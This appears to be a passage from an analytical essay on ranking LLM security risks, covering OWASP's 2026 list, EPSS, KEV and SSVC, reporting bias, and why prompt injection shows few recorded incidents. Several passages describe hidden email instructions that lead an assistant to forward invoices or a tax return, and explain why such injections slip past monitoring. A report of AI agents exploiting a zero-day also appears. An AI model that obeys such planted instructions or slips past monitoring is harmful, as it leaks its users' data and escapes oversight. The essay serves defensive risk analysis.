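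Random noise is a serious problem in small collections. MITRE ranks software weaknesses without a vote, and it calculated its latest ranking from 39,080 CVE records, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*. It also ranks the weaknesses behind a much smaller set of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In that ranking, the weakness in 11th place had only four records. MITRE warned that a single record could change the order beyond tenth place, so it published only a top ten.

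OWASP's corpus is large enough that chance should matter much less. If its 6,639 records are split among about 12 categories, the average is around 550 per category. Chance would typically change such a total by about 23 records, or 4%, if the events were independent. That could swap two categories with similar totals, but it couldn't move a category from the top of the list to below tenth place. The large disagreements must have other causes, such as real differences in harm, unequal reporting or classification errors. More years of data from the same databases would repeat any unequal reporting or classification errors.

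Problems with the corpus are a better reason than noise to give incident counts a low weight. The corpus mixes vulnerability records with records of harm, has no denominator, and leaves out 14% of the records because they lacked detail. Supply chain failures on the web list show how misleading public vulnerability records can be. Practitioners can allow for some of these gaps because they know about breaches that never became public.

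But expert votes have errors too. Even if the 221 people were a random sample of practitioners, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points, and people who choose to answer a survey are not a random sample. The votes and the databases may also share some errors, because practitioners read the same news that the databases are compiled from. Averaging the two sources does little to remove shared errors.

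Giving incident data a low weight can also stop it from correcting voters' mistakes. Suppose voters rank a risk last out of ten, but it causes the most harm and ranks first in the incident data. With OWASP's weights, its average rank would be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, which would probably leave it in the bottom half of the list. A security team that read only the top five would then miss it. Misinformation may be such a case, or it may rank too high in the incident data because the databases collect too many wrong answers.

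OWASP takes the low incident count for prompt injection as a sign that defences are working, and it would presumably have taken a high count as a sign of danger. If so, prompt injection would have ranked first whatever the count. OWASP's explanation may well be correct, but it would need evidence from outside the corpus to show this, such as the number of attacks that defences blocked.

The formula for the best weight also assumes that the vote and the incidents estimate the same thing. If the vote measures practitioners' worries, as Advait Patel told ReversingLabs, the weighted average doesn't estimate anything in particular, and more data wouldn't determine the correct weight. A company planning next year's budget might care most about what experts expect, while an insurer pricing kinds of loss that have occurred before might care most about past incidents.

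Steve Wilson, the project's founder, described the 2026 edition in OWASP's announcement as "testing that community expertise" against real incidents. A test is most informative when its result is kept separate from the opinion being tested. The 2026 document states, in a passage that Invicti quoted, that the disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did". A single combined rank hides those disagreements. Misinformation ranked near the top in one source and near the bottom in the other, but its combined rank of seventh makes it look like a moderate risk on which everyone agrees. Separate columns for the vote and the incidents would let the accountants see such disagreements and decide which source is closer to their own situation.

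## Ranking individual vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation

A team with 100 unrepaired flaws and time to fix ten needs a ranking of individual flaws, not of risk categories. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), cites research estimating that companies repair 16% of their vulnerabilities each month, while only about 5% of all vulnerabilities have a recorded attack. Companies could therefore keep up with attackers if they knew which flaws would be exploited.

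As with the categories, expert judgement came first and evidence from attacks later. One advantage of this evidence over OWASP's corpus is that it starts from a list of all published CVEs, so analysts can calculate what share attackers exploit and check their predictions against later attacks.

### Severity scores

Analysts usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. They answer a fixed set of questions, such as how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and how it would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Experts designed the formula that turns the answers into a score.

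The basic score describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, noted that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs use. High scores are also too common to be much help. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a team that fixes everything rated 7.0 or higher may have to fix more than half of all published vulnerabilities.

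CVSS also doesn't reflect how freely AI agents can act. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for this. According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS combines the CVSS base score with a score for agentic risk, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. Lakera, another security company, listed autonomy, memory and interaction with other agents among the features that affect the agentic score.

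AIVSS appears to rest on expert judgement rather than observed attacks. The newsletter Quiddity credited version 0.5 to more than 100 experts. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether attackers favour the flaws that score highest. OWASP released version 0.8 in March 2026, so the system is still at an early stage. Rating a flaw higher when the agent has more freedom to act is reasonable, but nobody can tell how much higher without data on attacks.

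### The catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since 2021. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw:

- It has a CVE identifier.
- There is reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier.

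The catalogue counts failed attacks as evidence of exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers. It excludes scanning for a flaw and researchers' demonstrations, which many incident databases don't separate from attacks. However, it records attacks whether or not they caused harm.

The main weakness of CISA's catalogue is its limited coverage. Mell and Spring counted 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVEs and a tenth of the share that the earlier research found attackers had used. They attributed the gap to the catalogue's focus on systems that matter to the US government and critical infrastructure. A flaw missing from the catalogue isn't necessarily safe, and CISA can add a flaw only after attackers have used it on somebody.

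### Predicting exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) tries to identify flaws before that happens. It gives each published CVE a probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. Empirical Security calculates the scores, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes them.

EPSS is a machine-learning model with about 1,400 inputs, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. The inputs include published attack code, threat reports and details from the NVD. The training labels mark which flaws attackers tried to use, and they come from a small number of security companies with sensors on their customers' networks. The model learns which inputs were associated with past attacks and uses them to score other flaws.

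EPSS's developers deliberately leave past attacks out of its inputs. When they tried including them, the model gave them so much weight that any flaw without a recorded attack scored low. EPSS scores therefore tend to be too low for flaws that attackers already use, and the developers advise users to prioritize direct evidence of attacks over the score. A team could first fix its flaws that are listed in KEV, then use EPSS to rank the rest.

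Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compared EPSS with CVSS. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more meant fixing 50.7% of all flaws and covered 74.6% of those that attackers used. Selecting flaws by EPSS score gave about the same coverage with only 6% of all flaws fixed, and attackers used 47% of the flaws selected. These figures imply that attackers used only about 6% of the flaws selected by CVSS score.

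The company planned to release version 5, the current version, on 15 June 2026. It measured how well each version ranked exploited flaws above others, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. On the same data, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. The developer ran these tests itself, but the improvement over severity scores is too large to dismiss as a minor choice of method.

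A new version of the scoring model can also make a flaw's risk appear to change. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June, probably because of the new model rather than a sudden interest among attackers.

An EPSS score estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited somewhere, not the chance that a particular company will be attacked. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reported that fewer than 5% of exploited vulnerabilities reach more than 10% of organisations. Even a vulnerability with a score of 90% may therefore never be used against a given company.

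### Choosing ten flaws out of 100

Suppose the vendor of the accountants' email assistant has 100 flaws to deal with and can fix ten this month. All the figures in the table are invented, and the probabilities are assumed to be correct.

| Kind of flaw | Number | CVSS score | Chance that attackers use each one this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, rarely attacked | 8 | 9.8 | 1% |
| Critical, often attacked | 2 | 9.1 | 40% |
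| High severity, often attacked | 8 | 7.5 | 30% |
| Medium severity, rarely attacked | 82 | 5.0 | 1% |

Attackers would be expected to use 4.1 of the 100 flaws. If the team works in order of severity, it fixes the ten critical flaws. The expected number of exploited flaws among them is:

8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.40 = 0.88

If it works in order of probability, it fixes the two critical flaws that attackers often use and the eight high-severity ones:

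2 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.30 = 3.20

The same amount of work deals with more than three times as many exploited flaws. Ten flaws chosen at random would include 0.41 exploited flaws on average, so ranking by severity is still better than choosing at random.

However, the team presumably cares about losses as well as the number of flaws. Suppose an attack through a critical flaw costs £2 million and one through a high-severity flaw costs £50,000. Fixing flaws in order of severity then prevents an expected loss of £1.76 million, while fixing them in order of probability prevents £1.72 million. With these probabilities, fixing by severity prevents the larger loss whenever an attack through a critical flaw costs more than 30 times as much as one through a high-severity flaw.

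Ideally, the team would multiply each flaw's probability of exploitation by the loss expected if it were exploited. Multiplying EPSS by CVSS isn't a good substitute, because a CVSS score of 9.8 doesn't mean twice the loss of a score of 4.9.

### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed with CISA, gives a decision instead of a score. In CISA's version, an analyst works through a tree of questions:

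- Is there no sign of exploitation, a public proof of concept, or an active attack?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control of the affected system?
- How important is the system to the organisation's essential work?
- How badly could an attack affect public well-being?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means also watching it more closely. "Attend" means bringing the flaw to a supervisor's attention and repairing it faster, and "Act" means bringing it to senior leaders' attention and repairing it as soon as possible. A flaw that attackers are exploiting automatically to take total control of an essential system would be rated "Act". The GitLab prompt-injection flaw, which CISA rated as having total technical impact but no known exploitation, would usually be less urgent.

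SSVC combines evidence with expert judgement. The answer to its first question can come from observed attacks, but experts decided which combinations of answers lead to each outcome. SSVC also considers the organisation's circumstances, which EPSS doesn't.

US civilian agencies must now use a similar set of questions to decide how quickly to fix flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a compulsory directive issued on 10 June, bases urgency on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. According to Tenable, a security company, the deadline depends on which of the 16 possible combinations of answers applies. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check the affected systems for signs of a break-in.

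The rules extend to some private suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, will make its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December. A vendor that sells a hosted AI assistant to an agency could therefore have to use exploitation evidence even if it prefers severity scores.

### Estimating past exploitation

Mell and Spring proposed a way to estimate how many exploited flaws the KEV catalogue misses. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that somebody has already observed an attack on it. They divide the time since its first score into 30-day windows and calculate:

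LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ × d/30)

Here p₁ is the EPSS score on the first day of the first window, p₂ is the score for the second, and so on. The last window may be shorter than 30 days, so the formula reduces its score in proportion to its length, d. Each bracket is the chance of no observed attack in one window. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of no observed attack in any window, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one.

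Repeated low EPSS scores can add up to a high LEV. A flaw in a WordPress plug-in never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but its LEV reached 0.70 over 20 windows.

Mell and Spring treated the result as a lower bound because EPSS scores are too low for flaws with a history of attacks. But the result could also be too high. Suppose 100 flaws each have an EPSS score of 10% for 12 monthly windows, and attackers use the same ten flaws every month. The scores are right on average each month, yet the formula gives every flaw a 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, probability of having been used. It would estimate that attackers had used about 72 flaws when they had used only ten.

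The results give some reason to worry about this. For all CVEs, the formula's expected number of exploited flaws was 39,925, or 14.6% of the total, whereas Cyentia put the observed share at about 6%. Mell and Spring warned that the figures for older flaws have more errors, and their estimate for CVEs published since March 2023 was only 1.5%. They also listed dependence between the scores as a possible source of error, and said that nobody could properly test LEV without exploitation data that were not publicly available.

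One proposal gives each flaw the highest of three values: its EPSS score, its LEV probability, and 1 if it is in the KEV catalogue. This could help a team find neglected flaws, but it isn't a forecast for the coming month, because LEV and KEV concern past exploitation.

### LLM software in the catalogue

By November 2026, CISA had added at least seven flaws in two LLM products, Langflow and LiteLLM, to the KEV catalogue. Langflow is a tool for building agents, and LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application call models from many suppliers. The table lists six of the seven flaws.

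| Added to KEV | Product | CVE | What the attacker can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | A missing login check |
| March 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | A page that runs Python code from anyone |
| May 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | A key check that lets in database commands |
| May 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 | Weak checks on which websites can send requests |
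| June 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | A preview function that runs a user's commands |
| August 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Functions that strangers can combine to run code |

The seventh was another LiteLLM flaw, which CISA added on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The same batch included flaws in Kestra and Starlette, general-purpose software that some AI products use. In November, CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, which is AI software for labelling medical images but not an LLM application. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reported that AI agents had used the flaw to gain full control of a system.

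Attackers can exploit all six flaws in the table without any action by a language model. The Langflow flaw from March lets an attacker send Python code to the server, which runs it (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). The LiteLLM flaw from June lets any logged-in user run commands through a function for previewing an MCP server (The Hacker News, 2026). Ma and colleagues found 75 flaws in LLM software that also worked without any action by the model.

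Attackers can exploit a flaw before CISA adds it to the catalogue. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reported that attackers began using one flaw in late April, days after it became public. CISA added it to the catalogue in May. A team that waited for that entry would have been exposed in the meantime, and a forecast that updates daily might have helped.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured these methods separately on AI software, so it is unclear whether EPSS would have given a warning. The published performance figures cover all CVEs, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Seven cases would be too few for a useful test, because even if EPSS had given high scores to five of them before the attacks began, a 95% confidence interval for its coverage would run from about 29% to 96%.

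### Flaws without identifiers and attacks that sensors miss

EPSS and the KEV catalogue require a CVE, which many flaws in hosted models never receive. Even flaws with a CVE identifier can be missing from the official list that security tools read. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 public CVE identifiers that had no CVE record. The accountants can still calculate a CVSS score or use SSVC for a flaw without a CVE, but they have to find the evidence of exploitation themselves.

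The catalogue also requires a clear remedy, and prompt injection has no complete fix. A specific case could qualify if the supplier had an update that blocked it, but a general weakness in how models read text probably could not.

The sensors also miss some attacks. EPSS's developers acknowledge that detection systems report only what they can observe and what their makers program them to look for. Empirical Security wrote that the exploitation data for its commercial model come mostly from network detections. A sensor can recognise a known attack on Langflow because the attacker has to send code to a particular address, but it is much less likely to recognise an attack made through a polite email that asks an assistant to forward the latest invoice.

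This could reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose the eight critical flaws with an estimated 1% chance of exploitation depend on hidden instructions that sensors miss, and their true chance is 35%. Working in order of severity would then fix 3.6 exploited flaws on average, while working in order of estimated probability would still fix 3.2. A performance test using the same kinds of sensor wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its data would also lack the missed attacks.

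## How unequal reporting changes a ranking

Missed attacks can put individual flaws in the wrong order, and they can do the same to whole risk categories. The number of records in a category depends on how many events occurred and how likely each one was to be recorded:

expected records in category k = Nₖ × pₖ

Nₖ is the number of events in category k. The reporting probability, pₖ, is the chance that each event appears in the corpus under the right category. For simplicity, the formula assumes one record per event and excludes records that a classifier wrongly adds from other categories.

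An event adds to the right total only if somebody detects it, somebody discloses it, a database admits it and a classifier puts it in the right category. The reporting probability is the product of the chances at these four stages, each calculated among the events that got through the stage before:

pₖ = P(detected) × P(disclosed, if detected) × P(admitted, if disclosed) × P(correctly classified, if admitted)

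The table uses hypothetical figures to compare two kinds of event. In the first, someone steals a file through an instruction hidden in an email, as happened to the accountants. In the second, a chatbot gives a customer a false answer, as when the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy.

| Stage | Theft by hidden instruction | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects it | 20% | 80% |
| Somebody discloses it | 25% | 50% |
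| A database admits it | 50% | 75% |
| A classifier puts it in the right category | 80% | 100% |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 30% |

Suppose 1,000 thefts and 200 false answers occur in a year, and the corpus records 2% of the thefts and 30% of the false answers. It will have about 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 records of thefts and 200 × 0.30 = 60 of false answers. False answers will have three times as many records as thefts, although thefts were five times as common.

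None of the four stages would have reversed the order on its own. Detection favors false answers the most, by a factor of four, but thefts had a fivefold lead and would still have ranked higher. Together, the four advantages multiply to 4 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 15, which exceeds that lead. Fixing only one stage may also achieve little. For example, a perfect classifier would raise the number of recorded thefts only from 20 to 25.

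### When the true order survives

If category A has more events than category B, it will also have more expected records as long as:

N_A / N_B > p_B / p_A

A stays ahead of B in the reports only if its lead in events is larger than B's advantage in reporting. In the example, A has five times as many events, but B's events are 15 times as likely to be reported, so the order reverses. A whole list keeps its true order only if this condition holds for every pair of neighbours in that order.

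If one category has three times as many records as another, it is more common unless its events are at least three times as likely to be recorded. A threefold difference in reporting is plausible for false answers and thefts, so a threefold lead in records is weak evidence of which is more common. A lead of 100 to one would be much harder to attribute to reporting.

Underreporting does not change the ranking if it affects every category equally. If both categories had a 5% chance of being reported, the corpus would have about 50 thefts and ten false answers, which preserves both their order and their ratio. This corpus has 60 records, fewer than the 80 in the misleading one, so a database's overall coverage is a poor guide to whether its ranking is correct.

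### Why more records don't help

The counts also vary by chance. In the example, chance would typically change the gap of 40 records by about eight. Over ten similar years, the expected totals would be 200 thefts and 600 false answers, and chance would typically change the gap of 400 by about 25. The gap would grow from five to 16 times the random variation, so an analyst would become more certain that false answers were more common.

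A very small corpus might be slightly more likely to give the right order. With a tenth of the events, the expected totals are two thefts and six false answers, and thefts would outnumber false answers by chance about 3% of the time. In the ten-year corpus, the chance of that is practically zero.

More data reduces random error because high and low counts tend to cancel out over time. Unequal reporting inflates the count of false answers relative to other problems every year, so this bias does not cancel out. More records would reduce it only if they came from a source with different gaps.

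### False trends

The same formula applies to one category over time. If the number of events grows by one factor and the reporting probability by another, the number of records grows by the product of the two. Suppose 500 attacks happen every year, but better detection and more press interest raise the reporting probability from 2% to 4% and then to 8%. The corpus will contain 10, 20 and 40 records for those years, and readers may wrongly conclude that attacks quadrupled in two years. If attacks had fallen from 500 to 300 over the same period, the records would still have risen from 10 to 24.

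People inferred doubtful trends from vulnerability databases long before language models. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, objected to a news article headed "SQL injection vulnerabilities surge to highest levels in three years". The figures came from the NVD, which gets its entries from CVE, and Jericho pointed out that CVE isn't guaranteed to cover every public vulnerability. A rise in such figures could mean that programmers made more mistakes, that researchers looked harder or that the catalogue included a larger share of what they found.

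New laws can have a similar effect. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, reported that a European reporting duty had taken effect on 11 September and said it was not aimed at excessive agency. If the duty leads companies to disclose more of the events it covers, those events will seem to surge in late 2026. Excessive agency could then fall in a ranking by incidents without becoming less common.

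The reporting probability can also fall as a type of incident becomes familiar. News outlets will cover the first airline chatbot to invent a refund policy but may ignore the thirtieth, so a corpus built from news could show a decline in such incidents even if passengers receive as many false answers as before.

The true number of incidents can rise because more firms use an application, even if the risk to each firm stays the same. If two in every 100 firms with an email assistant suffer a theft each year, and the number of such firms grows from 1,000 to 5,000, annual thefts will rise from 20 to 100. Analysts need the number of firms to tell whether the risk has changed, but incident databases seldom include it. Enkrypt AI states that its registry doesn't provide base rates for the use of agents.

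### Associations that exist only among public cases

Unequal reporting can also distort conclusions about why events happen. Suppose there are 1,000 breaches, half at well-known companies and half at obscure ones, and half of each group cause large losses. Journalists learn of 40% of the breaches that involve a well-known company, a large loss or both. They learn of only 2% of the small losses at obscure companies.

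| Company | All breaches: large loss | All breaches: small loss | Public: large loss | Public: small loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 250 | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Obscure | 250 | 250 | 100 | 5 |

Across all the breaches, a company's fame is unrelated to the size of its loss. But when only public breaches are counted, half of those at well-known companies were costly, compared with 95% of those at obscure companies. An insurer that studied only public breaches might wrongly conclude that obscure companies are bad at limiting damage and charge them more.

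Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises here because either fame or a large loss is enough to attract a journalist, so an obscure company in the news almost certainly had a large loss. Unequal reporting doesn't always create a false association. If fame doubled the chance of coverage and a large loss doubled it again, large losses would make up two-thirds of the public cases instead of half, but that share would be the same for famous and obscure companies.

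Studying only attacks with visible results can mislead analysts about which LLM applications are vulnerable. Suppose prompt injections become public only when stolen data turn up somewhere. Every public case will then involve an assistant that could send data out, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that an assistant without that ability is safe. An attacker could still plant an instruction that makes an assistant used by accountants misstate a figure in a summary. The accountants might assume the model had made an ordinary mistake, and the case would never enter the corpus as an injection.

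### Prompt injection's low count

Rock Lambros leads the OWASP list with Steve Wilson, according to Cyber Security News. He published some of the missing figures in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and 12th by incidents. The incident records came from CVE, GitHub's advisories, OSV and AIAAIC.

The vote was a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. Press reports described hundreds of voters, but journalists may have confused the survey with the wider project. Even if the 29 were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the vote is noisy too.

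Lambros measured the agreement between the vote and the incidents as a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so, as he acknowledged, the two rankings may agree moderately or no better than chance. If the calculation treated each risk category as one observation, thousands more incidents would do little to narrow the interval, because there would still be only about a dozen categories.

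OWASP attributes the low count to the defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes its document as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti went further and wrote that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". That doesn't follow, as the next table shows with three invented situations in which prompt injection has 20 records.

| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks | Share recorded | Records |
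|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences stop nearly everything | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Attackers rarely try | 100 | 50% | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Victims rarely notice | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 0.04% | 20 |

In the last case, defences fail half the time and 50,000 attacks succeed. The count is the same as when defences stop 99% of attempts, so it can't show which situation is real.

At least five explanations could account for the low count, and more than one may be true. Investigators would find different things outside the public databases depending on which explanations are true.

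| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence effect | Many attempts that defences block or contain, and more harm where defences are weak | Logs of attempts and outcomes from applications with different defences |
| Missing CVEs | Many valid reports of injection that never received an identifier | Vendors' full lists of reports, including those they declined |
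| Labelling by consequence | Many records under other headings in which injection was the cause | A random sample of the corpus, relabelled by cause |
| Undetected attacks | Successful injections in old logs that nobody noticed | A search of stored logs at randomly chosen organisations |
| Real rarity | Few attempts, even on applications with no defences | Decoy applications that record every attempt |

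Lambros emphasised that prompt injections often lack CVEs, because they often have no version number, no patch and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. This must matter a great deal in a corpus that relies on vulnerability databases. But it can't be the whole explanation, because misinformation fits the CVE system even less well and still ranked near the top. Its records presumably came from AIAAIC, which doesn't require a CVE, so something else must explain why few injections entered the corpus through AIAAIC.

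Labelling incidents by consequence could be that reason. A classifier can see from a news report about stolen medical records that data leaked, but often not how. There is also some evidence that injection is a more common cause than its rank suggests. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) described a separate OWASP report on AI agents, which found injection to be a common factor in most of the incidents it covers. OWASP also linked injection to six of the ten categories in its list for agents. An incident in any of those six could have been caused by injection but recorded under a different label.

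The hand-classified sample of 100 GitHub advisories, in which an advisory could have several labels, suggests the same thing. Injection ranked third in the sample but 12th in OWASP's corpus, although GitHub's database is one of OWASP's sources. OWASP's other sources may explain the difference, and the sample covered only about a year. But if OWASP's classifiers gave each record only one label, relabelling the same records by cause could move injection up several places.

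Labelling error is also the easiest explanation to test, since OWASP already has the records. Two people could relabel 300 of them. If they attributed 20% to injection, for example, rather than the classifiers' 2%, labelling error would account for much of the gap. If they also found 2%, OWASP could rule it out for the records that state a cause. They would have to exclude the other records, because people can't identify an injection either when a report doesn't say how the data leaked.

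The argument that attacks go undetected rests on how monitoring works. Lambros wrote that most detection relies on signs such as errors, repeated attempts and malformed output. A model that follows a planted instruction produces a fluent, confident answer, which a monitoring system is likely to classify as normal. The accountants' assistant forwards invoices every day, so one more message wouldn't stand out. This argument is stronger for quiet thefts than for destructive attacks. Most companies would notice if an agent deleted their customer database, though they might blame the agent rather than an attacker.

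Attackers may also have little need for prompt injection. The flaws in LLM products that CISA has added to its catalogue of exploited flaws are ordinary weaknesses, such as a missing login check, which can give attackers direct control of a server. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing company Citadelo, described exploitation of prompt injection in real applications as increasingly rare and credited prevention. OWASP's incident ranking can't show such a trend, because 2026 was the first year OWASP had one.

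### Whether the defence effect can be wrong

One objection to the defence effect is that it can explain away any low count. Someone who ranks a risk highly can cite a high count as evidence that the risk is serious, or attribute a low count to good defences. The same argument could justify ranking model theft first. Because it fits every possible count, it gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

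OWASP also applied it selectively. Companies spend heavily on preventing data leaks too, yet sensitive information disclosure ranked high by incidents. Defences could explain the gap between the two categories only if they suppressed injection much more than leaks. Nobody has published figures that show this, and several people connected with OWASP have described defences against injection as weak. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP called injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers were improving their techniques faster than models were learning to detect them.

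A defence can prevent incidents without stopping the model from being fooled. An accounting firm's AI assistant, for example, could obey a stranger's hidden instruction and draft a reply with a tax return attached, but need a bookkeeper's approval to send it. If she deletes the draft, no data leave the firm and no incident database records the attack. An imperfect defence can also keep the count low. If it stops 95% of attacks, the number of incidents is a twentieth of what it would have been, even if attackers keep finding new ways through.

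OWASP could also argue that a list of priorities should reflect what would happen if teams stopped defending themselves. Measles is rare in countries where most children are vaccinated, and that is no reason to stop vaccinating. This is a fair point, and it means a count of actual incidents can't settle the order of such a list. But doctors know the vaccine works from trials and from outbreaks among unvaccinated children, not from the low number of cases. The equivalent evidence for prompt injection would be a higher rate of harm in applications that lack a defence, after allowing for differences in how often attackers target them.

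That evidence would refute the defence effect if decoys attracted almost no attempts, or if applications with strong and weak defences suffered similar harm when attackers sent them the same instructions. The effect would also fail to explain the ranking if defences reduced data leaks just as much.

OWASP described mature teams that spend real money on defending against prompt injection, but many users of LLM applications are more like small accounting firms with no security team. If defences keep the incident count low, incidents should be common at these firms, but the public databases don't show many. Small firms may depend on the defences that vendors build in, or they may be the least likely to notice an attack and report it. In the second case, defences would explain only part of the low count, and undetected attacks would explain the rest.

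Lambros's own account was more cautious than his project's published document. He said that the vote and the incident data contradicted each other, and that the project couldn't tell which one was wrong.

### Misinformation's high count

Misinformation has the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote but high by incidents. OWASP takes this as a sign that practitioners underestimate it. In a passage that Invicti quoted, OWASP writes that a wrong answer turns into a wrong action "more often than the vote assumes".

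Mend.io, which sells security tools for AI-written code, offered a reason in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. People who work in security concentrate on attackers, but many failures happen without one, when the model's output is wrong and something downstream relies on it. This seems plausible, since OWASP's voters came from the security field. However, Mend.io also wrote that failures without an attacker were the most expensive. As far as anyone has reported, OWASP's ranking counted incidents, and a count doesn't show what they cost.

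The other explanation is that the corpus includes AIAAIC, a database of AI harms, including harms unrelated to security. Of OWASP's ten categories, misinformation is the closest match for a false news story written by a chatbot or a faked video of a politician, so a classifier built around those categories would probably put both there. But OWASP's category is about applications giving their users wrong answers, which doesn't describe a faked video. The open dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* also mixes security incidents with other harms, listing deepfakes alongside prompt injection and jailbreaks.

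The rank of misinformation therefore depends on which databases OWASP chose, and could go from last to first without any change in what happened to users. Suppose 900 of the classified records came from AIAAIC, 600 of them about misinformation, and the vulnerability databases contributed no misinformation records. Misinformation would then have had no records without AIAAIC, and 1,200 if OWASP had added a second database of the same size and mix with no overlap.

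OWASP could test this by reading a random sample of the misinformation records and counting how many describe an LLM application whose wrong answer harmed somebody who relied on it. The higher that share, the more of its total the category would keep. If the share were 20%, most of the category's high rank would come from events of another kind. Removing the AIAAIC records and counting again would be a worse test. Wrong answers don't get CVEs even when they cause serious harm, so misinformation would fall whether or not its records described such harm.

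Even then, we wouldn't know whether the voters were wrong. They may know that wrong answers are common but think each one does little damage, or they may not consider misinformation a security problem. A survey could separate these possibilities by asking practitioners how often a wrong answer causes a loss, how large the loss usually is and whether the risk belongs on the list. If they neglect the risk, they should underestimate how often losses occur, compared with companies' own logs, but their estimates could be accurate if they only define security more narrowly.

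OWASP's warning about misinformation also doesn't match the records that probably support it. OWASP is worried about wrong answers that set off work or action inside a company. Invicti gave the example of a coding assistant that reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, after which an engineer spends three hours looking for it. No journalist will hear about this, so the incident has almost no chance of reaching AIAAIC. The corpus could therefore overcount misinformation because it includes faked videos, and undercount it because it misses failures like this one.

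The two disagreements need separate explanations. Removing every misinformation record would only move prompt injection from 12th to 11th. If OWASP relabelled stolen files by cause, the totals for prompt injection and information disclosure would change, but misinformation would hardly be affected.

### Spending where the two sources agree

Lambros recommended spending first on risks where the vote and the incident data agree, because the two are independent sources of evidence. On OWASP's list, that favours sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The advice is reasonable, but the two sources aren't fully independent and may both be biased towards visible failures. When an agent with real tools fails, the failure "shows up in what it does", as Michael Bargury put it in OWASP's announcement.

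The advice has a worse problem for risks that rarely become public. If the reporting probability for prompt injection is very low, the incident data will never match the vote, however many attacks succeed. A company that waited for a match would keep putting off work on prompt injection, and if it suffered no visible attacks in the meantime, it would feel that it had been right to wait. Lambros partly guarded against this by advising companies to weight the rankings against data on their own exposure. For the accountants, that would mean checking what their assistant can send, to whom, and what it has already sent.

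## Statistical methods for estimating what was not reported

The accountants can search their own assistant's outbox, but an analyst ranking risks for everybody has to use public records. The analyst can borrow methods that ecologists, drug regulators and insurers have used for decades to deal with incomplete records. Each method fills a gap in the data with an assumption, and some of these assumptions are doubtful for LLM applications.

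### Dividing by exposure

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, pointed out that a raw count mixes how likely people are to report an event, how much they use the system and how often each use does harm. Dividing by exposure removes the effect of how much people use it:

recorded rate = records / exposure

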